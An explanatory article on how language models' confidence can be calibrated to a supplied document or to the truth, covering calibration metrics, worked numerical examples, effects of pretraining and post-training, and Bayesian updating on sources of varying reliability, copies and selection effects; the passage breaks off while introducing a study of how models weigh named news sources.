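# Calibration relative to context and calibration relative to the world in language models

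## Two things a model's confidence can be right about

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence turn out correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also attach a confidence to their answers, and researchers check it in the same way. But when a model is working from a document, "correct" can mean either that the answer matches the document or that it is true of the world. Suppose someone asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and pastes in an article that gives the year as 1957, although the bridge opened in 1937. The model answers 1957 and, when the user asks how sure it is, writes "95%". Researchers call a written figure like this a stated confidence. Here it is far too high for the year the bridge opened, but if anything too low for the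 year given in the article.

Such cases are easy to make on purpose. *ClashEval* (2024), a test of how models handle altered text, took Wikipedia passages containing a year and moved the year in steps of 20, up to a century in either direction. A passage edited to support a false answer is called a counterfactual document. The same problem also arises without deliberate editing, because web pages go out of date and people make typing errors.

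The pasted article is part of the model's context, meaning all the text that comes with a question, including retrieved documents and earlier conversation. The model can also draw on its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is whatever it can answer from its trained weights alone. When it has no documents, it gives a closed-book answer. Many products instead run a search first and place the results in the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Perez (2026) recounts in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* that Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020 because a model's memory may be incomplete or outdated, or may lack the fact altogether. A knowledge conflict occurs when context and memory support different answers, as they do for the bridge if the model has 1937 in its weights.

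### Faithful answers and true answers

Researchers call an answer faithful, or grounded, if the supplied text supports it, and factual if it is true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) defines a faithful claim as one that the retrieved documents entail, and a true claim as one that established, verifiable knowledge supports. Neither implies the other. The answer "1957" is faithful to the article but false, while "1937", answered from memory against the article, is unfaithful but true. Fadeeva and colleagues object that methods for catching hallucinations (fluent statements that are made up or wrong) often conflate the two, and so flag true statements because the retrieved pages do not contain them.

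A text can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use two labels that reflect this difference. Under the faithfulness label, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual label, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. So a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails under the first label but passes under the second.

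Perez gave models a brief of computed facts about a city neighbourhood, then labelled every claim for both its source and its correctness. Correctness labels alone could not have distinguished a model that used the brief from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

The task often determines which label matters, so inspecting the answer is not enough. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies general question answering might not. They propose that every such verdict presupposes a reference world, which determines what counts as true,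 and a conflict policy, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree. Judging whether a model's confidence is right also depends on both.

### One confidence, two labels

The formal definition comes from work on classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

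In their illustration, a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and 80 of them should be right. They worked with image and document classifiers, where each input comes with one label and nobody needs to ask what "correct" refers to. An answer based on a supplied document has two labels. Let S be 1 if the context supports the answer and 0 if it does not, and let T be 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The same confidence p can then meet either of two conditions:

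- calibration relative to the context: P(S = 1 | confidence = p) = p
- calibration relative to the world: P(T = 1 | confidence = p) = p

It can seldom meet both. A model that satisfies the first condition has an average confidence equal to the share of its answers that the context supports. A model that satisfies the second has an average confidence equal to the share that are true. Whenever those shares differ, no single number per answer can be calibrated in both senses, however good the model is. (Equal shares do not guarantee success either, since the supported answers and the true ones may be different answers.)

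Both conditions concern long-run frequencies, and a test set is finite, so evaluators sort answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, accuracy_b is the share of answers in the group with label 1, and confidence_b is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

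A model can have a low ECE and still be no help in telling good answers from bad, so evaluators usually report a second measure, which looks only at the order of the confidences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, a study of stated confidence in RAG, write it as

AUROC = P(confidence of a correct answer > confidence of an incorrect answer)

for one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Neither formula specifies what "correct" means. An evaluator can put S or T into either of them.

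### A hundred questions

Suppose model A answers 100 questions, each with one document that answers it. Eighty of the documents are right and 20 are wrong. A repeats the document every time, with 95% confidence. The documents support all 100 answers, so the ECE against the documents is |1.00 − 0.95| = 0.05. Only 80 answers are true, so the ECE against the truth is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. An evaluator who checks the answers against the documents will correctly find A slightly underconfident, while one who checks them against an encyclopedia will correctly find it overconfident.

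Model B also repeats every document but always gives 80% confidence. Its ECE against the truth is 0 because its errors cancel. Its confidence is 20 points too low on each of the 80 questions where the document is right and 80 points too high on each of the 20 where the document is wrong, so the errors in each direction total 1,600 points. B's confidence reflects how often documents in this collection are wrong, but not which ones.

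Now suppose that 20 of the documents have an old date at the top. Of these, 8 are right, compared with 72 of the other 80. Model C also repeats every document, but it gives 40% confidence when the date is old and 90% otherwise. Its ECE against the truth is also 0, but unlike B's, its confidence partly separates true answers from false ones.

| Model | Confidence | ECE against the documents | ECE against the truth | AUROC against the truth |
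|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% always | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% always | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 80 answers, 40% on 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 |

There is no column for AUROC against the documents because all the answers are supported, so there are no unsupported ones to compare them with. A is the best of the three when judged against the documents, but it has the worst ECE when judged against the truth.

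Errors that cancel, like B's, also occur in real data. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a predictor that scores how likely a model's answers are to be correct. Among computer-security answers that it scored between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, a close match. Then they split the answers by the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Accuracy was 50.0% where the reasoning weighed several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, but average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The answers were split by the model's reasoning rather than by the quality of a document, but the arithmetic is the same as B's.

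One remedy is to require calibration within many overlapping groups at once, which statisticians call multicalibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) motivates it with a score that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, but can still be perfectly calibrated overall. The groups must be identifiable without knowing the answers. It would be unfair to require B to be calibrated separately on right and wrong documents, because B would have to give 100% for the first and 0% for the second, and a model that could do that would hardly need the documents. It is fair to require calibration within groups defined by the date at the top of the document, and C meets this requirement while B does not.

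The mix of documents matters as much as the label. Model A's ECE against the truth falls from 0.15 to 0 when 95 of every 100 documents in the collection are right, and rises to 0.35 when 60 are, although the model itself is unchanged. Calibration therefore depends on both the label and the distribution of question–context pairs, and a statement that a model is well calibrated is incomplete without them. Detommaso and colleagues include the distribution in their definition, under which a score is calibrated only "with respect to" some distribution of prompts, answers and labels. They take no position on the label, and assume that somebody has already marked each answer good or bad by some criterion.

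### Supposing a document true, and treating it as evidence

The phrase "confidence given the context" is similarly ambiguous, even before an evaluator picks a label. Let A be the answer, D the proposition that the document's contents are true, and E the event that a document with those contents appeared alongside the question. The phrase could mean P(A | D), the probability of the answer assuming the document is true, or P(A | E), the probability of the answer when the document's appearance is treated as evidence. For the bridge, the probability of 1957 is about 1 on the first reading, but it should be close to 0 on the second for any model that has firmly learned the 1937 date.

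The confidence that is right given the context and the confidence that is right about the world differ most when a document is absurd. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models plausible and implausible passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge. One implausible passage said that a massive dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model that assumes the passage is true should be certain that the party made the grooves. If the model instead treats the passage as evidence about the world, it should barely change its beliefs about the geology and should mostly learn something about the passage itself.

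Philosophers have a worked-out account of the first reading. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) describe supposing something as provisionally accepting it as true, for the sake of argument, and adjusting one's other opinions to fit. Indicative supposition concerns what one would expect on learning that the supposition is true. The standard model for it is ordinary conditional probability: P(A | D) = P(A and D) / P(D). One may suppose D however improbable it was to begin with, as long as its probability was not zero.

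This is close to asking whether the context supports the answer, but not identical. If 70% of a firm's staff work in Leeds according to an article, then, assuming the article is right, a randomly chosen employee works there with probability 0.7. The article does not entail that this employee works there, so S is 0. The two agree when the text settles a question outright, such as one about a date.

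The second reading needs more information, as Grünwald and Halpern show with an old puzzle in *Updating Probabilities*. Of three prisoners a, b and c, two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. Suppose the jailer tosses a coin when he could name either. He must name b if c is the survivor, but he names b only half the time if a is the survivor. Hearing "b" is therefore twice as likely if c survives as if a does, and a's chance of dying is still 2/3. If a considers only the fact that b dies, a and c seem equally likely to survive, and a's chance of dying falls to 1/2. That calculation ignores that the jailer would have named someone in any case. Being told that something is true can give different information from the fact itself, depending on how the speaker chooses what to say.

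The jailer in the puzzle never lies. Documents come with no such guarantee, so anyone who treats one as evidence needs a view on how it came to be there and also on how often sources like it are right. (Bayes' rule turns that second quantity, the source's reliability, into the size of the update.)

Which kind of calibration a user wants depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants calibration relative to the context. If the contract sets the notice period at 30 days, the summary should too, and the model's confidence in it shouldn't depend on whether 30 days is usual or wise. A nurse who pastes in a web page and asks what dose is safe for a child wants calibration relative to the world, because a misprint on the page could harm the child even if the model repeated it faithfully. RAG systems lean towards calibration relative to the context by design. Liu, Wang and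 colleagues describe the standard approach as treating retrieved text as more authoritative than the model's own memory, and they point out that this assumes the search step returns accurate and consistent evidence.

Sun and colleagues include tasks in which a good response gives both the passage's answer and the remembered one and explains that they conflict. Sometimes only the wording of the question shows which answer the user wants. "How much notice does this contract require?" is about the text, while "How much notice do I have to give?" is about the user's legal position. The contract is strong evidence of that position, but a statute may override it.

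## Why predicting text produces confidence about text

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Training it to act as an assistant comes later. Base models tend to be well calibrated, even though their training doesn't require them to state a confidence and doesn't label answers as true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and compared the probability a model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was right. For the largest models, the two agreed closely.

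Training a model to predict text probably makes it calibrated because a miscalibrated model predicts text slightly worse than it could, and training removes the flaws that are easy to remove. If so, the model's confidence is about which text comes next, and whether it is also about the truth depends on the text.

### Grouping answers by meaning

With lettered options, a single token is the whole answer. Open questions are harder, because a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore use what they call a collapsing function, B, which sorts every possible response into a class. For questions like this one, each class holds all the responses with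 the same meaning. The probability of class k, given the prompt x, is

π(k) = sum of P(z | x) over all responses z that B puts in class k

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, k*, and its confidence is π(k*). In practice the researchers sample 50 responses, have a second language model extract and group the answers where necessary, and count. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is B-calibrated if

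P(y is in class k* | π(k*) = p) = p, for every p

where y is the response in the data. This has the same form as the definitions of calibration in the previous section, but "correct" now means that the model's answer matches the one in the data. In a quiz dataset, that is the official answer. In the text that a base model learns from, it is whatever the writer put next.

### Miscalibration as wasted loss

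Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual text. Suppose that whenever a model is 70% confident, its top answer matches the data only 60% of the time. One could scale down every response in the top class until the class has 60% of the probability, and scale up all the others to fill the remaining 40%. The average loss would change by

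0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.023

The model now predicts better, though it has learned nothing new about any particular question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is B-calibrated exactly when its loss can't be reduced by this type of adjustment, which raises or lowers the probability of the top class based on its current value. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping responses and any distribution of data. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments could reduce its loss only slightly.

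Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a weaker result with a shorter argument. If we multiply the probability of every response above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 1 equals the total probability the model gives those responses minus their share of real text. If the two differ, the slope is not zero, so a small change in s would reduce the loss. This checks calibration at a single threshold, so it is a much looser requirement than a low ECE.

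Neither result shows that any actual model is calibrated. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on two further steps, which they conjecture. The first is that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that reduces its loss, it will have learned it during pretraining. They call this an assumption and cite a proof of something similar for simpler cases. The second step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it must already adjust the probability of opening with "The" or "It's". It can do this only if it can estimate, before it starts, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to identify the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had that information at every point in the response, but they don't prove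 that training would find the circuit.

Image classifiers are often trained on the same kind of loss, yet some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training practice. People who train classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on unseen data starts to rise, while people who train language models monitor that loss and stop when it rises.

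### Where calibration holds and where it breaks

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or when a model reasons at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

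Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a single sentence. Calibration error did not fall as accuracy rose. A weak model can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger models, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options.

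Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, leaving them underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often well short of unanimous. This fits the theory, since a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't tell beforehand what answer it will reach. The researchers also tested the explanation more directly by training a small add-on for each of five base models to predict the model's answers from the question alone. Calibration error was higher where the add-on predicted poorly, which was mostly with chain-of-thought. That comparison has only 15 data points, all from GSM8K.

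Models trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, using the same kind of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a third version trained further with direct preference optimisation. That method trains a model to favour responses that a judge preferred over ones the judge rejected, so the equivalence between loss and calibration no longer applies.

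Rewarding correct answers would make a model overconfident. Suppose its evidence favours one answer over another by 60 to 40, and each correct answer earns one point. Sampling the answers in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the likelier one earns 0.6. A model that learns to maximise the reward will give the same answer in all 50 samples, so its measured confidence will be 100% and its accuracy 60%. Kalai and colleagues point out that when tests mark answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" never scores, so a guess is always at least as good.

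Other evidence agrees that post-training often damages calibration:

- Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.
- *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.
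- *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

The damage can sometimes be reduced or avoided. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after an adjustment to temperature, a single setting that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as a reward, and calibration improved on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy. The effect on calibration seems to depend on which behavior is rewarded, rather than on reinforcement learning itself.

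All of these results concern probabilities or repeated samples. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether the confidence a model states in words becomes calibrated in the same way. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that earlier work on calibration over meanings covered only short, single-step answers.

### From likely text to true answers

What does this imply about truth? The following argument is an inference from the theory, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not make it themselves. Their result says that, at confidence p, the model's answer matches the answer in the text with probability p. The two ways of judging the model, by the text and by the world, can disagree about an answer only when the text itself is wrong. So for questions with one true answer, and a model that is B-calibrated,

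|P(model's answer is true | confidence = p) − p| ≤ P(text's answer is false | confidence = p)

If 2% of the answers in some kind of text are false, a model calibrated to that text can be miscalibrated about the world by at most 2 percentage points. Most reference works are probably accurate enough for this bound to be useful. But if most of the answers in a text are false, the bound rules out very little. After three chapters of a novel in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, the best prediction for a sentence about who won the battle is Napoleon. A base model that gives him a probability of 95% may be perfectly calibrated as a predictor of novels.

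The article that dates the Golden Gate Bridge to 1957 is a similar case. If a question about the opening date follows it, the text resembles a reading exercise, where answers generally repeat the passage. A good predictor of text should therefore favour 1957, even if 1937 is far more common in its training data. Pretraining tends to favour calibration relative to the context because most documents are internally consistent. But an article may open with a popular myth and then debunk it, in which case the best continuation contradicts the opening. Strictly, a base model's confidence concerns what a writer would put next. That coincides with what the context supports when writers are consistent, and with the truth when they are accurate.

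Nakkiran and colleagues also note that their theory strictly covers only the distribution the model trained on, though in practice they treat large models as if they had trained on the test questions' distribution too. A doctored document may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the theory doesn't predict how confident the model will be.

A calibrated model can produce falsehoods even when its training text is entirely true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that for arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from patterns in the data, the rate of false statements must be close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In a later paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays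 wrong. Such errors are compatible with good calibration relative to the world. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will nearly always name the wrong one, but with only about 0.3% confidence. Falsehoods copied from text are more dangerous because the model can be highly confident in them.

### Imitated falsehoods and continued errors

Researchers noticed this kind of copying early on. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, asks questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, and larger models tended to do worse on it. That year, OpenAI also reported that its code-writing model Codex produced worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one. Later experiments found that false worked examples in the prompt could also lead models to give false answers.

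The evidence on whether language models are calibrated on TruthfulQA is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to apply to this dataset, because its questions are unlike ordinary text. But Kadavath and colleagues found their models well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and in that format larger models did not do worse. This may be because a list of lettered options looks like an exam, and exam questions are mostly followed by correct answers, whereas a bare question about a superstition could appear in any kind of text.

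A related problem arises when a model's own mistakes become part of its context. Kadavath and colleagues mention in a footnote that their models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else supplied. To a predictor of text, a transcript full of errors is evidence that more errors will follow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They rewrote the earlier turns to control what share of the model's past answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training causes this.

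In the same experiment, versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue the pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the transcript may have weakened its influence. But reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5's score fell only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not generally restore their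 accuracy. In a number puzzle where the researchers could measure how similar two solutions were, attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were also closer to it in structure than attempts made without it.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. *Pigeonholing* (2026) comes somewhat closer by running each problem 50 times, so that consistent success can stand in for confidence. If a model's initial confidence protected it, the problems it solved reliably on its own should also be the ones it solved after seeing mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73 after two wrong earlier turns. For GPT-4.1 it was only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.30 after two wrong turns to about zero after ten. In some models, then, a good record on a problem offers little protection against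 a bad context. (A later section covers confidence itself when documents are false.)

### Odds stated in the text

If next-token training favours confidence about the context, one might expect models to do best when the context alone determines the right probability. For example, if a marble is drawn at random from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the probability of red is 99/197, or just over 50%. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) built some 200,000 problems of this type and measured the probability that each model gave to each option. Most problems were about drawing coloured objects, others were short stories (lightning strikes one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars), and a few thousand asked for a random whole number from a given range. In the marble example, GPT-4o gave red a probability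 of 99.7%.

Lovering and colleagues explicitly prompted all 12 instruction-tuned models for probabilities that matched the numbers, but every model was poorly calibrated. They compared the models with a crude rule that always gives 70% to the option with the larger number. On their measure of distance from the right probabilities, where 0 is perfect, the rule scored 0.15 on the colour problems and the best model scored 0.30. On the short stories, no model did better than a rule that gives 100% to the option with the larger number.

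The errors followed patterns that had nothing to do with the odds:

- **Word identity and order.** With 51 purple objects listed before 98 white ones, purple has a probability of 34%, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 99.8%. When white came first, the same model usually chose whichever colour had the larger number. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the second option instead.
- **Frequency.** The researchers looked up how common each number is in a large public collection of text. In base models, calibration on the colour problems and stories was worse when one number was much more common than the other. In the GPT models, which are instruction-tuned, a bigger difference tended to go with better calibration.

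Instruction tuning raised the probability that models put on the valid options, which for base models was only 30% to 54% on the colour problems, but it also concentrated too much of that probability on one option. When asked to pick a random number, base models were closer to the right distribution (0.13 to 0.21 on the same measure) than their tuned versions (0.22 to 0.71). Lovering and colleagues attribute part of that difference to base models giving every option a low probability.

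These failures don't refute the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts agreement with what people write. A writer who mentions 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones does not draw a marble to decide how the sentence ends. Text about chance events is therefore a poor sample of their outcomes, and even a perfect predictor of that text could miss the stated odds. This is also an inference, but it shows that next-token prediction does not guarantee calibration relative to the context, in the sense of respecting what the text implies.

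Fine-tuning can make models better at drawing random numbers from a named distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models on this task with 24 families of distributions and held back 12 other families for testing. The error typically fell by a factor of two to four, both on the held-back families and on new parameter settings of the training families. The training also made some models worse at arithmetic reasoning.

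## How far a document should move a confidence, and how far it does

When a document contradicts an answer a model remembers, the model should usually become less confident in that answer. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.9 for answer A and 0.1 for answer B, and nothing else is possible. For the Golden Gate Bridge, A could be 1937 and B 1957. A source then gives B. Let r be the source's reliability, the probability that it states the true answer. If B is true, the source gives B with probability r. If A is true, it gives B only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. After reading the source, the probability of B should therefore be

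P(B | source gives B) = 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r))

This comes to 0.68 if r is 0.95, 0.50 if r is 0.9, and 0.14 if r is 0.6. A model that assumed the source was right would put B at 1 in all three cases.

Counting cases shows why these numbers are calibrated. Suppose a well-calibrated model starts with a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B on each of 1,000 questions, so that A is true in 900 of them and B in 100. A source with a reliability r of 0.95 gives B in 95 of the 100 cases where B is true and in 45 of the 900 where A is true. B is therefore true in 95 of the 140 cases where the source gives it, or 68%. A model that follows Bayes' rule is calibrated relative to the world if its starting probabilities and its value for r are right. A model that answers B with 100% confidence is calibrated relative to the context, but its confidence is too high relative to the world by 32 percentage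 points, or by 86 if r is 0.6.

The rule is simpler in odds. The odds on B start at 1 to 9, and a source that gives B multiplies them by r/(1 − r), where r is the source's reliability. That factor is 19 for a reliability of 0.95, 9 for 0.9 and 1.5 for 0.6. With two possible answers, the source should overturn the model's answer only if r is higher than the model's confidence in that answer. A source that agrees with the model should raise its confidence. If r is 0.9 and the source gives A, the probability of A rises from 0.9 to about 0.99.

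A model rarely knows r exactly. Suppose a page is equally likely to come from a careful reference work (r = 0.95) or a careless blog (r = 0.6). If the page gives B, the probability of B rises to 0.28, and the probability that the page came from the reference work falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a surprising claim, like the one about the dance party on Phobos, is evidence about both its subject and its source.

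### What the source would have given otherwise

The formula assumes that whenever the source is wrong about A, it gives B. With a date, a mistake could land on many different years. If honest errors spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the source gives B by mistake with probability (1 − r)/10 rather than 1 − r, and the results change a great deal:

| Reliability | P(B) if every error lands on B | P(B) if errors spread over ten answers | P(B) supposing the source is right |
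|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1 |

A source that is wrong 40% of the time can now overturn an answer the model held with 90% confidence, because the source's errors would rarely match the one alternative the model already thought possible. Common misconceptions are closer to the first column of results, because people who get those questions wrong tend to give the same wrong answer.

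Now suppose the source would give B whatever the truth, as an advertisement or a page planted to mislead a search engine might. It is as likely to give B when A is true as when B is true, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and B stays at 0.1. The page may look authoritative and may even happen to be right, but it carries no information about the question.

In all of these cases, how far the document should move the model's confidence depends on how many times more likely the document would be to appear if B were true than if A were true. The source's reliability alone doesn't determine this ratio, which also depends on what the source reports when it is wrong and how the document reached the model.

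### How the document was chosen

Suppose someone looks through ten pages about the bridge, each with a reliability of 0.95 and with errors that are independent and always land on B. They show the model a page that gives B if they can find one. If B is true, they almost certainly will. If A is true, they still will 40% of the time. The page therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.5, rather than by 19, and B rises only to 0.22. If they had a hundred pages to look through, B would stay at about 0.10. The text of the page and the reliability of its publisher are the same in each case. (This assumes that the model knows how the person searched but not what the other pages contained.)

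The general principle, which philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, is that people should base their probabilities on everything they have learned, including how they learned it. Arthur Eddington illustrated this with a man who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. His catch is genuine, but it would have contained no small fish however many there were in the sea. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

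Grünwald and Halpern's puzzle of the three prisoners has the same structure. They also discuss coarsening at random, the statistical term for the condition under which one can safely ignore the selection and update on the fact alone. The condition holds if the chance of being told the fact is the same in every situation where it is true. The jailer breaks this condition because his chance of naming b depends on whether a or c survives.

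Retrieval can also easily select documents for the claims they contain. If a user asks "Why did the Golden Gate Bridge open in 1957?", a search engine that matches words will favour pages containing 1957, even if nearly every page on the web gives 1937. A person who pastes in an article because it surprised them is also selecting by content. The model can sometimes see the query or the user's explanation, and it should take these into account when estimating how strong the evidence is.

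### Copies of the same report

Evidence from independent sources adds up quickly. If eight sources with a reliability of 0.6 all give B, and their errors are independent, each multiplies the odds of B by 1.5, and its probability should rise from 0.1 to 0.74. If seven of the eight copied the first without checking it, the copies add nothing and the probability should rise only to 0.14. Search results often contain syndicated articles and pages that quote each other, so the number of pages that agree can be a poor measure of the evidence.

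Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks call the accidental reuse of one observation "data incest", and economists call people's failure to account for it "correlation neglect". Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to language models in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They point out that a chatbot's own answer can cause the problem if someone quotes it in a document that later enters the chatbot's context. They also cite Schuster, Gautam and Markert, who found that repeating a claim can reverse a model's preference between sources.

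The test prompts ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open, and state a starting probability. In one example, the starting probability that the valve is open is 0.65. Ava, an observer who has made 8 correct measurements and 2 incorrect ones, reports that it is open. If every reliability was equally likely before her record was known, the best estimate of hers is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, and her report should raise the probability to 0.85. If Cleo then reads Ava's report and repeats it without making a measurement, the probability should stay at 0.85.

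Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on thousands of such problems and compared two training methods. The simpler method trained the models towards the exact Bayesian probability for each prompt. With this method, eight rounds of copying moved the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by an average of 1.0 in Qwen and 1.1 in Phi, when they should not have moved. A shift of 1.0 would take a confidence of 85% to 94% or to 68%. The second method also penalised the models whenever a copy changed their answer or a new observation changed it by the wrong amount, which cut the drift to about 0.1.

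A model could achieve low drift by ignoring all new reports, so the researchers also compared pairs of prompts with the same author and the same result. In one prompt, the author had made a new measurement, and in the other, the author had copied an old one. The score measured how closely the difference between the model's two answers tracked the correct difference, with 1 as the ideal. With the simpler method, Qwen scored 0.03 and Phi scored 0.07, so they barely distinguished a copy from a new measurement. With the second method, they scored 0.78 and 0.77.

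The comparison is a little unfair to the simpler method, because its training prompts contained no copies and every report in them was new evidence. The experiment shows that small models can learn to discount copies when the prompt labels them, and that accurate training targets aren't enough if the examples contain no copies. It doesn't measure how ordinary models treat duplicated search results, which are unlabeled, so the model would first need to detect them.

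### Whether models weigh sources by reliability

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of how models respond to named sources. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, from trivia to national statistics, and recorded each first answer. They then told the model that a particular news site had given another figure, and asked, "What do you think now?" The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in reliability, measured by a score that combines several published ratings. The experiment had nearly 670,000 trials.

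The researchers judged the models against three axioms:

- **Source discernment.** A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source.
- **Truth discernment.** It should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was.
- **Correct defense.** If its first answer was right, it should keep it when a source contradicts it.

In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed with all three axioms.

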